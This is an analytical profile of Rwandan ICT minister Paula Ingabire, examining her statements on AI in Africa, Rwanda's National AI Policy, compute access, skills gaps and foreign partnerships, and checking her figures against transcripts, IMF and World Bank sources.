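# Paula Ingabire on AI opportunity, risk and inclusion in Africa

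## Who is Paula Ingabire, and where has she spoken about AI?

Paula Ingabire (born 1983) is a Rwandan computer engineer and politician who has been Rwanda's Minister of ICT (information and communications technology) and Innovation since 18 October 2018. Her ministry led the drafting of the country's AI policy. She speaks often about what AI could do for Africa, at the World Economic Forum's annual meetings in Davos, at conferences in Kigali and in interviews. Her main argument is that African countries should build AI, not only use what others have built. Rwanda has few resources for this. In a podcast interview with her, *Artificial Intelligence, 5G and the tech funds that Rwanda is using*, Ntayombya puts average earnings in the country at about a thousand dollars a year. Rwanda nonetheless sends medicines to rural clinics by drone and has launched satellites.

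### Career

Ingabire earned her first degree, in computer engineering and information technology, in Rwanda. The World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire* lists the University of Rwanda, while the Broadband Commission's *H.E. Ms. Paula Ingabire* lists the Kigali Institute of Science and Technology, which merged into the university in 2013. She then earned a master's degree in System Design and Management, which combines engineering with business training, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

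Before entering the cabinet, Paula Ingabire worked at the Rwanda Development Board, the government agency that promotes investment. GFTN's *Hon. Paula Ingabire* says she headed its ICT Business Development Department. She ran national programmes to put public services online and improve cybersecurity, and she coordinated Kigali Innovation City, a government project to bring technology work from across Africa to the Rwandan capital. She also coordinated the creation of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that coordinates digital policy and organises the Transform Africa Summit. Both projects aimed to make Rwanda a base for work that serves the whole continent, and the AI policy her ministry later produced has the same aim.

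President Paul Kagame brought her into government in a reshuffle that cut the cabinet from 31 members to 26, half of them women. In 2019, before she championed AI, she was promoting blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, as a help to Rwandan health care and tourism.

She still appears to be ICT minister in December 2026. On 21 October 2026 she spoke as minister at an event at BK Arena in Kigali, where 10,000 people came to meet the president, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). A week later, RNA News' *Uwacu Julienne a été nommée Ministre de la Fonction Publique* (2026) reported a new minister for public service and labour, not for ICT. A photo caption in *Rwanda's next accomplishment*, Fairbanks's article in the Kigali newspaper The New Times, gives her name as Paula Musoni, so searching for that name may turn up more of her remarks.

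Her links to the World Economic Forum are unusually close for a minister. She has sat on its Board of Trustees since 2020, advises its network of technology policy centres, and was a founding board member of its EDISON Alliance, a group of companies and governments that aimed to bring a billion people online. The Forum has also given her some of her most prominent platforms.

The biographies published by the Forum, GFTN and MWC Kigali (*Hon. Paula Ingabire*) all introduce her as a "Rwandan technology enthusiast" and continue in almost the same words, so they add little to one another and probably come from one official text. The Forum says that Apolitical, a network for public servants, named her one of the 20 most influential people in digital government in 2020, while GFTN gives the year as 2019.

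### The National AI Policy

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* (2023). The consultancy calls it the first such policy in Africa, which is true only if "policy" is defined narrowly, because Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021. Ingabire's ministry developed the policy with the national utilities regulator. They had help from a German development programme, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and the Rwandan branch of the Forum's network of policy centres.

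The stated vision, in the summary that Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation published as *The National AI Policy* (2023), is for Rwanda to become "a global center for AI research and innovation". One of its five objectives is to make the country "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion"; the others concern skills, data, public services and private business. The policy picks out five flagship sectors:

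- health care
- banking and digital payments
- e-commerce and trade
- transport
- agriculture

The policy's 14 recommendations fall into six areas. Skills, computing infrastructure and data are "enablers", adoption by government and by business are "accelerators", and ethical guidelines are the only "safeguard". Secondary accounts of the policy are sometimes unclear. Hanyurwimfura (2026), in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*, lists science and education among its priority areas for using AI, though neither is a flagship sector. The same account gives the approval date as April 2023 but elsewhere describes the policy as forthcoming.

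The share of the policy devoted to skills depends on what is counted. In an allAfrica opinion piece, *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha puts it at roughly 70% of the substantive content. In the government's summary of the implementation plan, 21 of about 75 activities, or 28%, come under the skills heading. Most of the other headings also include training, and counting it narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

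The policy had little confirmed funding at the start. The New Times reported soon after the approval that it would cost $76.5 million over five years, and that at least $1.2 million, under 2%, was already funded or budgeted. The plan began in the 2023/24 financial year, so by December 2026 it was in its fourth year. Nobody had formally evaluated it by the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025), and a Responsible AI Office inside Ingabire's own ministry is responsible for monitoring it. In June 2026 the Cabinet approved a separate National AI Agency, as KT Press reported in *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as cabinet approves new agency* (2026).

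### Compute, the digital divide and AI sovereignty

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems. Training a system, by having it learn from very large amounts of data, takes far more power than using it afterwards. Hatem Dowidar, who heads the telecoms group e&, made this point in a discussion with Ingabire at Davos in January 2025, which the World Economic Forum transcribed. He concluded that countries without much energy could use AI trained elsewhere. Rwanda's policy describes access to compute as a difficulty for start-ups and industry, and proposes to measure progress by the price of cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) in Rwandan francs.

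The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that can use digital technology and those that cannot. At another Davos panel that month, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Reinventing Digital Inclusion* (2025), the American investor Robert F. Smith said that some 3.5 billion people had no broadband when the pandemic began and about 2.5 billion were still unconnected. Building networks closes only part of this gap, because many people live within range of a signal but do not go online. Specialists call their share of the population the usage gap. Fatoumata Ba, who co-founded the online retailer Jumia, gave the same audience the example of a woman in Côte d'Ivoire who flew to Dubai or China every two weeks to buy mobile phones for resale, and who asked Ba what the internet was.

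AI sovereignty is a country's or region's ability to control the data, systems and rules behind the AI it depends on. People disagree about whether this requires the machines to be inside that country or region. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African technology company Cassava Technologies, told the inclusion panel that "compute for Africa will have to be in Africa". At the other panel, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that Africa would fall behind if every country refused to use a data centre outside its own borders. He wanted the East African states to share one. Dowidar thought a country could keep control of its data in a ring-fenced facility abroad. All three sell digital infrastructure or services, so each had a commercial interest in the answer.

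Whitehead (2026) reported in *'A Market, Not a Participant'* that Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, believes a country either takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it. On that view, a data centre in Kigali would not be enough to make Rwanda a participant if foreign firms owned everything that ran in it.

### Where she has spoken

Ingabire's documented appearances since 2024 include the following.

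- 2024, Doha: a Doha Forum panel on competitiveness in "intelligent economies", which the Embassy of Rwanda in Qatar summarised in *Minister Paula Ingabire Highlights AI's Role in Driving Economic Growth* (2024).
- 21 January 2025, Davos: "Reinventing Digital Inclusion", a panel on the digital divide.
- 22 January 2025, Davos: "AI: Lifting All Boats", a panel on AI and growth in poorer countries.
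- Autumn 2025, Kigali: an interview on homegrown technology at MWC Kigali, a mobile industry conference, with Benamara (2025), in *Rwanda's Digital Blueprint*.
- 21 January 2026, Davos: "At the Cusp of Healthcare for All", a panel with Bill Gates that The New Times' *World Economic Forum kicks off in Davos* announced beforehand.
- 29 June 2026, Cairo: talks with Egypt's ICT minister on joint AI projects, the subject of allAfrica's *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership* (2026).
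- 1 September 2026, Kigali: a statement on AI for farmers at the Africa Food Systems Forum.
- 21 October 2026, Kigali: remarks to young people on digital skills and jobs, at BK Arena.

Some of Ingabire's appearances are hard to date. She addressed a World Bank event on a "Digital and AI Compact" for Rwanda, but ITWeb Africa's *Rwanda advances digital and AI agenda* gives the day only as Wednesday. Kagina's *Minister Ingabire urges innovators to build AI solutions with values, ethics* describes Ingabire's interview with a podcast called The Rundown and gives its release date as 15 April, without a year.

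The largest AI meeting in Rwanda was the Global AI Summit on Africa, which the government hosted with the World Economic Forum on 3 and 4 April 2025. President Kagame spoke on the first day. Ingabire's part in the summit is harder to establish, as is her part in the AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025), the Forum's meeting in Tianjin (June 2025), the East African Community's science conference (2026) and the Transform Africa summits.

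### How good the record is

Three texts record her words at length. Two are the transcripts of the 2025 Davos panels, where she answered a moderator in front of people who sometimes disagreed with her. The third is the farming statement, *Here Is Our AI Plan to Reach 2.5 Million Rwandan Farmers* (Ingabire, 2026), a speech to possible funders that KT Press published under her name with a video.

The two transcripts of the "Lifting All Boats" panel differ in places. In the Forum's version, Ingabire says "we are really working" on a shared East African electricity supply. In Digital Watch's *AI* (2025), she says "already working", which would mean that the project had begun. The Forum's version also has her listing "compute and event data", where Digital Watch has the more plausible "even data". Neither transcript is reliable enough to support an argument that depends on a single word.

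Summaries are riskier to rely on than transcripts. According to the summary above Digital Watch's transcript, Ingabire said that Rwanda has 95% 4G mobile network coverage and 70% access to electricity. In both transcripts, she says in her opening answer that 93% of the population is covered and 81% of households have electricity.

Most of what she has said elsewhere is available only as a sentence or two in a news story. *Has the golden age of global health ended?* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) quotes one remark from the 2026 health panel, about AI taking over some of health workers' administrative tasks. *Rwanda Puts Technology at Core of Development, Minister Says* (Mwakalebela, 2026) also covers drones, farming and schools, which suggests how much a single quotation leaves out. Press accounts also contain mistakes. For example, allAfrica (2025) dated the inclusion panel "Tuesday, February 21",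 a month late. Many reports that look independent come from one newsroom, because allAfrica republishes articles from The New Times.

As a serving minister, she is bound by Cabinet decisions, and her speeches often have a practical purpose. In September 2026, for example, she asked the farming forum's donors and companies to "pick a part of this system and build it with us". Her figures for Rwanda's progress are therefore government claims that need independent confirmation. Her admissions of weakness deserve more trust, as when she told the same audience that a voice assistant for farmers had answered only 60% of questions correctly in testing. Her silence about a fault in her government's policy is weak evidence that she sees none.

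## What does she think AI can do for Africa, and why should Africans build it?

At Davos in January 2025, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that AI could lift global growth by 0.8%. Ingabire replied that even basic uses could bring Rwanda "at least 6% of GDP contribution", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Ingabire's examples were early warnings for farmers and quicker handling of taxes and social security claims. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Georgieva was describing an increase in growth and Ingabire a contribution to GDP.

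### The 6% estimate

The 6% comes from a study by the consultancy McKinsey and Ingabire's own ministry. The New Times reported the result as $589 million over five years, following the investment planned under the National AI Policy. The newspaper did not explain how the figure was calculated, or make clear whether AI would add $589 million a year by the end of the period or $589 million in total over the five years.

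Georgieva estimated that AI would add 0.8 percentage points to yearly world growth, raising it from about 3% to about 3.8%. Compounded over five years, that would make the economy about 4% larger than it would otherwise have been. If Rwanda's 6% is the yearly gain after five years, the comparable figure is 4%. If the $589 million is a five-year total, Rwanda's gain averages 1.2% of GDP a year, about half the average gain that Georgieva's estimate implies over the same period.

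Her figure of 0.8 is also the top of a range. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) puts the boost at "up to 0.8 percentage points", and Georgieva has told reporters that it could be as small as 0.1, according to Shalal's *AI may boost output but fuel divergence between rich and poor countries*.

Rwanda's figure is also out of date. The New Times had already reported the $589 million estimate in June 2023. Three years later, Umunota's *AI expected to contribute 6% to Rwanda’s GDP by 2030* (2026) reported that the ministry's permanent secretary had given the same sum as a forecast for 2030. That sum is 6% of a $9.8 billion economy. If some 14 million Rwandans earned about $1,000 each, the economy would be nearer $14 billion, and the sum would be about 4% of it. The ministry now says "up to 6%", whereas Ingabire said "at least", and President Paul Kagame has said 5%.

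In *Unlocking the Potential*, IMF staff Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) separately estimate AI's economic effect on sub-Saharan Africa from the share of work it can affect, the share of workers and firms that use it, and the saving on each task. They think current AI can change little in about 77% of the region's jobs, many of which are in farming and informal services. Under present conditions, they expect AI to raise productivity by only 0.2% over ten years. If adoption sped up and AI reached the farms, productivity would rise by 2.1% and GDP by 4%. McKinsey's five-year figure is therefore higher than the IMF team's optimistic ten-year figure. Rwanda could beat the regional average, since the team counts it among five comparatively well-prepared countries, but 6% is optimistic.

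### Results in health and farming

A year later, on a Davos panel with Bill Gates, Ingabire gave more specific examples. Software predicts where mosquitoes will breed, and drones spray those places. Ultrasound machines with AI help primary clinics diagnose pregnancy problems earlier, so they refer fewer women to hospital unnecessarily. Forecasts of demand for medical supplies help officials order before stocks run out.

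Mwakalebela reports all three without figures. Officials say malaria has fallen in the communities they sprayed. A decline would not show how much the AI contributed, because spraying kills mosquitoes however people choose the sites. A better test would compare sites the software picked with sites experienced health officers picked.

It is unclear how far Rwanda has got with one of the tools, which helps community health workers diagnose patients. The country has more than 60,000 of these workers, and malaria makes up around 70% of their cases. Mwakalebela writes that decision-support tools are already improving their diagnoses, and Ingabire said in Paris in February 2025 that such a tool had made them more efficient, according to The New Times (2025). Yet Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare* (2026), covering the same Davos panel as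 Mwakalebela, describes the tool as something the country wants. A small trial that the government hopes to extend would fit all these accounts.

Schindler and colleagues report that an AI tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya. OpenAI helped run the study, which took place in clinics whose staff have more training than village health workers.

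The evidence on farming is better. In Paris, Ingabire described early warnings and advice that draw on satellite images and soil data. Schindler and colleagues cite randomised trials in five countries, including Rwanda, in which digital advice raised yields by up to 15%, though not all digital advice uses AI. They also cite a study in which users of an AI text-message service had yields 16.6% higher, and farm incomes 23% higher, than similar farmers over one season. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning farmers at random, so part of the difference may be because keener farmers signed up.

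### The case for building

At the East African Community's 2026 science conference in Kigali, Ingabire argued against relying on tools built abroad, even though Rwanda could buy most of these tools there. She said the greatest risk was "remaining consumers of AI systems built elsewhere" and warned that systems trained on foreign data "may misdiagnose patients, misread markets, and misclassify crops".

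In *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda’s ICT Minister*, Nkurunziza quotes only one other sentence from Ingabire, which says that partnership must rest "on equity, not dependency". The warning that Africa risks embedding inequality in its future is the reporter's paraphrase. Nkurunziza doesn't attribute the passages about AI sovereignty and "foreign assumptions" to anyone in particular, so they are poor evidence of her views. In *Why East Africa must own its AI future, not import it*, Nyandwi attributes a similar warning at the conference to "experts".

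The claim about errors is sound, because AI systems learn from examples and do badly on cases unlike them. European medical records, for instance, include very few fevers caused by malaria, so a system trained on them may suggest influenza to a Rwandan health worker who sees malaria most days. Software trained to recognize crop diseases from photographs of American fields may fail on African varieties. Informal markets leave few price records for any system to learn from.

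Ingabire mostly implies, rather than states, that the patients and farmers harmed by these mistakes had no part in designing the system, and that its makers, far away, may never hear of them. From this she concludes that Africans need their own data, tools in their own languages, and their own developers. HLTH (2026) reports that at Davos in 2026 she stressed training models on local data. "Who would know our problems better than us?" she asked in her interview with Benamara.

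The argument from errors supports local data and local testing, but it doesn't show that Africans should make or own the systems. A Californian company with good Rwandan records could make an accurate tool, and a Kigali start-up that used European records would repeat the European mistakes. Nigerian data may not suit Rwanda either. To make the case for African ownership or production, Ingabire has to rely on her remark about dependency, or on an economic argument like the one Georgieva made in 2025. Georgieva said that anyone with a phone can get a diagnosis or a crop price from AI, but that making AI "an integral part of economic growth" takes much more.

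### The Kinyarwanda model

Building AI locally matters most where foreign systems perform worst. Kinyarwanda is probably one such case, because there is little digital text or recorded speech in the language from which AI can learn. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, Ingabire said that Rwanda had been working with start-ups on a language model to interpret and produce Kinyarwanda. She said its accuracy had risen from about 16% to about 86% in about eight months.

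The New Times, which reported the remark, does not name the start-ups, the task, the test or the people who ran it, so it is unclear what the accuracy figure measures. If the model was turning speech into text and got 86% of the words right, only about one in five ten-word sentences would be free of mistakes. If it was answering questions, one answer in seven would be wrong. Scores also tend to be higher when developers test a model on the same kind of material they trained it on, and may drop when people use it with other accents or on other subjects.

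The numbers are evidence of fast progress, but they do not show that the model is ready for a clinic or a farm. The farmers' voice assistant scored 60% in testing, so much can still go wrong. For example, a system may correctly interpret a question in Kinyarwanda about beans but have too little information about them to answer it.

Ingabire said in Paris that advice to farmers "has to be in a language that they understand", and she has good reason to think so. Schindler and colleagues cite an estimate that farmers are 60% more likely to take up a technique when the advice comes in their own language.

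### Adoption or invention

Brad Smith of Microsoft made the case against her emphasis on building at Davos in 2025. He cited *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding's history of three industrial revolutions. In Smith's summary, economic growth comes mainly from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, and the most important infrastructure is education, which gives people the skills to use it. The panel's moderator had just given an African example, noting that East Africans pioneered mobile banking with M-Pesa without having invented the mobile phone. On this view, Rwanda should acquire good AI and teach people to use it. Schindler and colleagues largely agree. They argue that countries benefit from adopting AI quickly and broadly, and need not be at the frontier of developing it.

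Ingabire acknowledged that "we never created drones," but said Rwanda had used them to carry medical products to rural areas, the idea had spread to other markets, and other countries were studying Rwanda's drone rules. This is a good defence of adopting technology cleverly, but it does little to show that Rwanda must invent its own.

She could have made a stronger reply by pointing to how AI works. Unlike a steam engine, which works as well in Kigali as in Cornwall, a language model that is excellent in English may be useless in Kinyarwanda. Somebody has to adapt it before it can spread, and that takes people who can work on models as well as people who can use them. Smith partly made this point himself when he called data scientists Africa's biggest shortage and said they were needed to make use of data in local languages.

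Diffusion also does not settle who controls the technology. A country can grow richer with imported AI and still suffer if the supplier raises its prices or leaves. Schindler and colleagues warn that countries with weak infrastructure may come to depend on services hosted abroad, with little bargaining power over data, standards and profits. Such dependence is a serious disadvantage for a small country, even if its economy grows just as fast.

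### AI as a cure for everything

In *AI is not Africa's savior*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) questions whether AI deserves so much of governments' attention. At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Okolo found too much "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve society's problems. A report handed out at a session co-sponsored by Google claimed that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Okolo points out that technology companies want African governments as customers.

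Okolo also criticised a plan, announced at the summit, to build a large language model for every African language, arguing that there was too little data and that small models that run on phones might serve people better. Okolo does not attribute either claim to Ingabire. Cheaper open models have since weakened the cost objection to such plans, but the shortage of data remains.

Ingabire's best answer is that "technology should solve specific problems, not exist for its own sake", as she told Benamara. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, complained on the 2026 panel of people with "hammers looking for nails", and praised Rwanda for choosing its priorities deliberately. But Ingabire also said in the Benamara interview that when Rwanda asks whether technology could meet its needs, "the answer is always yes", which is very close to the attitude Okolo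 criticises. Sands also pointed out that many primary clinics still have no electricity or internet connection, and in those clinics a power line may do more good than any software.

Okolo accepts that investing in electricity, telecoms and education to support AI would help people even if AI disappointed. Much of Rwanda's plan, particularly the training, is investment of this kind. The objection applies more strongly to spending that would be wasted without AI, such as specialised computing equipment.

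### Foreign money and foreign models

Several of Rwanda's most prominent AI projects rely on foreign funders or models. In 2025 the government launched an AI Scaling Hub with the Gates Foundation to take a few uses of AI beyond the trial stage. "Many countries have done pilots, but what happens?" Ingabire asked at Davos (Jerving, 2026, *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*).

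That same day, 21 January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000. They committed up to $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, or about $50,000 a clinic, to bring AI to 1,000 primary clinics by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. OpenAI's announcement, *Horizon 1000*, calls it a "pilot initiative", so Rwanda has not yet moved beyond pilots.

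In February 2026 the government also signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, covering health, education and the public sector. By Ingabire's argument, models from either company could misdiagnose Rwandan patients until someone tests them on Rwandan cases. The two sides are also not equal partners. Ingabire said she was "very grateful that the Gates Foundation has chosen Rwanda", according to Medical Device Network.

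Calling this hypocrisy would be unreasonable, because training the most capable models costs far more than Rwanda can afford, and patients would wait longer for help if the government refused foreign ones. Sands gave the example of refugee camps in Chad, where AI reads tuberculosis scans because there are no radiologists. The National AI Policy recommends giving Rwandan companies access to "international and world-class cloud computing services" and does not promise self-sufficiency.

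Her standard was equity, and whether the partnerships meet it depends on their terms, including who controls the patient data, whether Rwanda can replace one company's model with another's, and who pays for the clinics' tools after 2028. The government can also use its own spending to help local firms. Kamanzi's *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* describes a procurement scheme in which agencies set out a public problem and companies compete to solve it while keeping the intellectual property. A company can win with an application that runs on a foreign model.

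### What "building" means

Building AI can mean training a model from scratch, adapting an existing one with local data, or designing an application around a model someone else runs. Ingabire switches between these meanings. In Paris she said homegrown solutions need people who "understand how to build these models" and people who can "leverage these tools".

The National AI Policy is most ambitious on research, and its summary proposes tracking citations of AI papers. Most of what Ingabire describes is more modest. The start-ups trained the Kinyarwanda model, though it is unclear whether they began from scratch or from an existing model. The drones were foreign machines used in a Rwandan delivery system. She said the goal of the Anthropic agreement was to "design and deploy AI solutions" with "an emphasis on our context" (quoted in TRT Afrika, 2026).

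In practice, the building she describes is mostly adapting models and designing applications, so she is closer to Smith than her warning about "consumers" suggests. This addresses much of her worry about errors if Rwandans test the results on Rwandan patients and crops. It does less to reduce dependency, because an application that runs on a company's model can fail when the company changes or withdraws the model.

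Open models, which anyone may download and run, can reduce that risk without the cost of training from scratch. Schindler and colleagues report that open models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are becoming more popular among African developers. A country can keep using its copy whatever the maker does next, provided it has somewhere to run it.

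## What does she say Africa lacks, and how would she close the gaps?

Ingabire thinks African countries lack places to run AI models. At Davos in January 2025 she said they also lacked skilled people, affordable devices and internet access, money for start-ups, electricity and data. Many of her remedies involve countries pooling their resources, because few could afford these things alone.

### Internet access and electricity

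Mobile networks now reach most Rwandans. In January 2025, Ingabire put coverage at 93% of the population and household electricity access at 81%, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The New Times (2025) reported the coverage figure as 90%. A later brief from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), *Assessing Rwanda’s Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, puts 4G coverage at over 95% of the country's area, with nearly everyone in reach. This is only weak confirmation, because UNDP took the figure from a 2024 survey by Rwanda's own statistics institute.

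*Building Africa’s digital future*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that 9% of people in Africa live outside mobile broadband coverage and 600 million have no electricity. Rwanda's coverage is close to the African average, but its access to electricity is much better, since about two in five Africans have none.

Ingabire is more concerned about the usage gap, meaning people who live within coverage but don't go online. She blamed poor digital skills and the price of devices and internet access, but didn't say how large the gap was. The World Bank agrees that uptake in Rwanda is low and gives the same causes, in a passage quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Rwanda Country Economic Memorandum*. The Bank also recommends stricter enforcement of competition rules and more sharing of infrastructure between operators. Ingabire's list doesn't include these measures, which a government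 could take without buying people phones.

### The "vaccine model" for devices

Ingabire treats training and devices as one problem because people cannot learn digital skills without a device to practise on. Rwanda has about three million students in a population of 14 million. She told the inclusion panel at Davos that she had been discussing a "vaccine model" with organisations such as UNICEF, which buys vaccines on behalf of many poorer countries. Governments would pool their device orders to negotiate a lower price with manufacturers, then arrange loans or instalments so that buyers could spread the cost.

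At an illustrative price of $100 each, three million basic tablets would cost $300 million, or about 2% of Rwanda's $14 billion economy. If a joint order with other countries cut the price by 20%, Rwanda would save $60 million and pay $240 million. If the tablets lasted four years, they would cost $60 million a year, about four times the yearly budget of the National AI Policy.

Pooling would help, but somebody would still have to find most of the money. Donors pay for many of the vaccines that the poorest countries use, but much less help is available for devices, which also need chargers and repairs. Digital Watch's *World Bank provides US$100m to accelerate Rwanda’s digital transformation* describes a project to help 250,000 households finance smart devices and to train three million people. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is matching the World Bank's money with another $100 million.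 The training target is 12 times the device target, so many of the trainees may have no device of their own to practise on.

### Skilled people

In Paris in February 2025, Ingabire said talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of Rwanda's AI policy and strategy, The New Times reported. When she launched the policy, she said skills made up 70% of it, according to a column by Carl Mabuka in allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026). Both figures are well above the 28% of planned activities listed under skills, though "maybe" suggests she was speaking loosely in Paris.

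The skills shortage itself is easier to establish. Brad Smith of Microsoft said at Davos that Europe had 14 times as many data scientists per person as Africa. He would make training them a priority, partly because it costs much less than building data centres, and Ingabire agreed that skills were one of the main areas for investment. UNDP also finds that Rwanda has too few advanced specialists, and that many officials who would have to choose and oversee AI systems know little about them.

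Mabuka, who works for a small software company in Kigali, needed someone to adapt a partly trained language model to Kinyarwanda. He could think of two people in the city who could do it, and both were booked for the year. This is only one employer's account, and Mabuka admits that his company would gain from a larger pool of talent. But Ingabire's plans for local AI depend on this kind of work, and two people could not do it for a whole country.

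Training more engineers may not be enough. Mabuka writes that a good Rwandan engineer can earn as much in a month working remotely for a Berlin company as in a quarter on a local contract. The government's latest response is the Rwanda Institute of Computing, a university institute for AI and cybersecurity. The Cabinet approved it on 24 July 2026 and expected it to open that September, according to allAfrica's *Five Things to Know About Upcoming Rwanda Institute of Computing* (2026). Unless local employers can pay more, many of its graduates may work for foreign firms. They would still spend their wages in Kigali, but Rwandan clinics and farms would gain little from their skills.

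Foreign employers are also an uncertain source of jobs. On 12 October 2026 Microsoft told staff in Nairobi that it was closing the engineering operations of its Africa Development Centre there, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026).

### Money for start-ups

Ingabire told the inclusion panel that venture capitalists complain to her that they see no companies worth investing in, while the companies complain that they see no funds. Both could be right, because a new company that can't get a small first investment may have nothing to show a larger investor.

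Her remedy is "catalytic financing", in which the government puts in early money, often as grants, to attract philanthropists and big companies. She admitted that the state probably could not afford enough of it. Strive Masiyiwa of Cassava Technologies told African policymakers on the same panel that start-ups need investors who take a share of the company, not loans, and that the continent had no domestic venture capital. Fatoumata Ba, who runs a venture fund, said that Africa had 17% of the world's people and 2% of its venture capital. About 80% of the deals were in Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa, which left about 20% for Rwanda and the rest of the continent.

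Rwanda has started small. According to eTrade for all, a programme at the Rwanda Development Bank had funded 22 companies by late 2025 and committed just over half of its €3 million. That is an average of about €70,000 a company, enough to build a prototype but too little to develop a large model.

Customers may help start-ups as much as grants do. In February 2026 the finance ministry issued an order that allows public bodies to buy ideas and prototypes as well as finished products, according to KT Press. A government contract gives a start-up income and a record of delivery, which should lead investors to take it more seriously.

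### Compute: spare capacity or priority

Ingabire wanted every country to have priority access to compute, whatever its wealth, so that all could develop to the same level. She had been at meetings about how large countries could pass their excess capacity to small ones. "I don't think that's the conversation we should be having," she said, according to Digital Watch. She raised the issue after the panel's moderator asked whether Donald Trump, who had returned to office the day before, could get in the way of Africa's digital plans, and she said yes.

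Spare capacity is computing power that its owner does not need at the moment. A hospital or start-up that relies on it could lose its service when demand rises in the owner's country, and demand for AI chips has been rising fast. Priority access would give poorer countries a supply they could plan around. Ingabire did not say who should grant it, at what price, or how to hold a company or government to the promise. Companies that sell compute have little reason to favour a small customer over one that pays more, so her proposal would need either subsidies or binding agreements.

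The shortage is real, but its size depends on the task. In May 2026, renting an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Renting eight for a week to adapt an existing model would cost a start-up about $18,200 in Africa and $9,800 at the global average price. The difference is more than eight years of average earnings in Rwanda, but a company with a €70,000 grant could pay either amount. Training a large model from scratch takes far more chips for far longer, and a grant of that size would not cover it.

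Rwandan companies can also rent chips abroad over the internet, and many do, though UNDP describes international cloud services as expensive for them too. Esther Kunda, a director general in Ingabire's ministry, calls access to high-performance computing "one of the biggest constraints" on small companies that develop AI. In allAfrica's *Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026), Kunda says the new National AI Agency will arrange shared capacity so that each company doesn't have to buy its own.

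Robert F. Smith, the investor on the inclusion panel, thought people exaggerated the need for the best chips. He said his companies already use AI on ordinary hardware to process insurance claims, and a government could manage parking tickets the same way. This is a good argument for many of the public services Ingabire wants to improve, such as tax and social security claims, but a weaker one for researchers who want to train a Kinyarwanda model.

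### Chip rules and foreign partners

Days before the panel, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule on AI chip exports. Brad Smith explained at Davos that it combined security standards with caps on how many chips certain countries could buy, and he thought the standards were enough. The caps never took effect, because the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025, shortly before they were due to apply, that it was rescinding the rule. African buyers avoided the caps, but the US government's reversal within four months supports Ingabire's wish for dependable access.

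She predicted that states without enough compute would turn to any partner willing to supply it, creating new alliances. A year later, at Davos in 2026, Masiyiwa and Brad Smith both predicted more specifically that China would provide the money if Western investors did not, according to GZERO Media's *Africa's AI future* (2026). GZERO ran the event in partnership with Microsoft, which competes with Chinese suppliers and would benefit if Western governments took the warning seriously.

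Ingabire's version is harder to test, because almost any deal would fit it. Rwanda's own recent agreements on AI models are with American companies. Her prediction is also useful in negotiations, because a supplier that fears losing a country to a rival may offer better terms.

### One data centre for several countries

Masiyiwa called having compute in Africa "not negotiable", because schools and government records would depend on the machines. This seems to conflict with Brad Smith's call for neighbouring countries to share a data centre. Smith's example was a $1 billion centre that Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, planned to build in Kenya.

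Smith argued that a billion dollars would be hard to justify for Kenya alone, because it comes to $20 for each of the country's 50 million people. Sharing the cost with Rwanda, Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia would reduce it to between $3 and $4 a head. For this to work, he said, the countries would have to form a "data zone", like a free-trade zone, and governments would have to move their own services onto the shared machines.

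A shared centre in Kenya would satisfy both Smith and Masiyiwa. They differ more over Dowidar's idea of ring-fenced facilities abroad, perhaps in the Gulf. Smith's company was already working on such arrangements, while Masiyiwa rejected doing Africa's computing outside the continent.

Ingabire is closer to Smith on sharing. She supports moving data across borders and combining demand, and both would be pointless if each country insisted on its own facility. Like Masiyiwa, she wants African countries to be more than recipients of leftovers. But in her main answers at Davos she did not say whether the machines must be on the continent, and her remark about finding a willing partner suggests that she cares more about getting access than about where the machines are.

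### What happened to the Kenyan data centre

The project stalled before construction began. President William Ruto blamed a power shortage, saying the centre would need a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 megawatts of installed capacity, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). That figure is for the full one-gigawatt plan. The first phase needed only 100 megawatts, about 3% of capacity, so a lack of power does not explain why that phase did not start.

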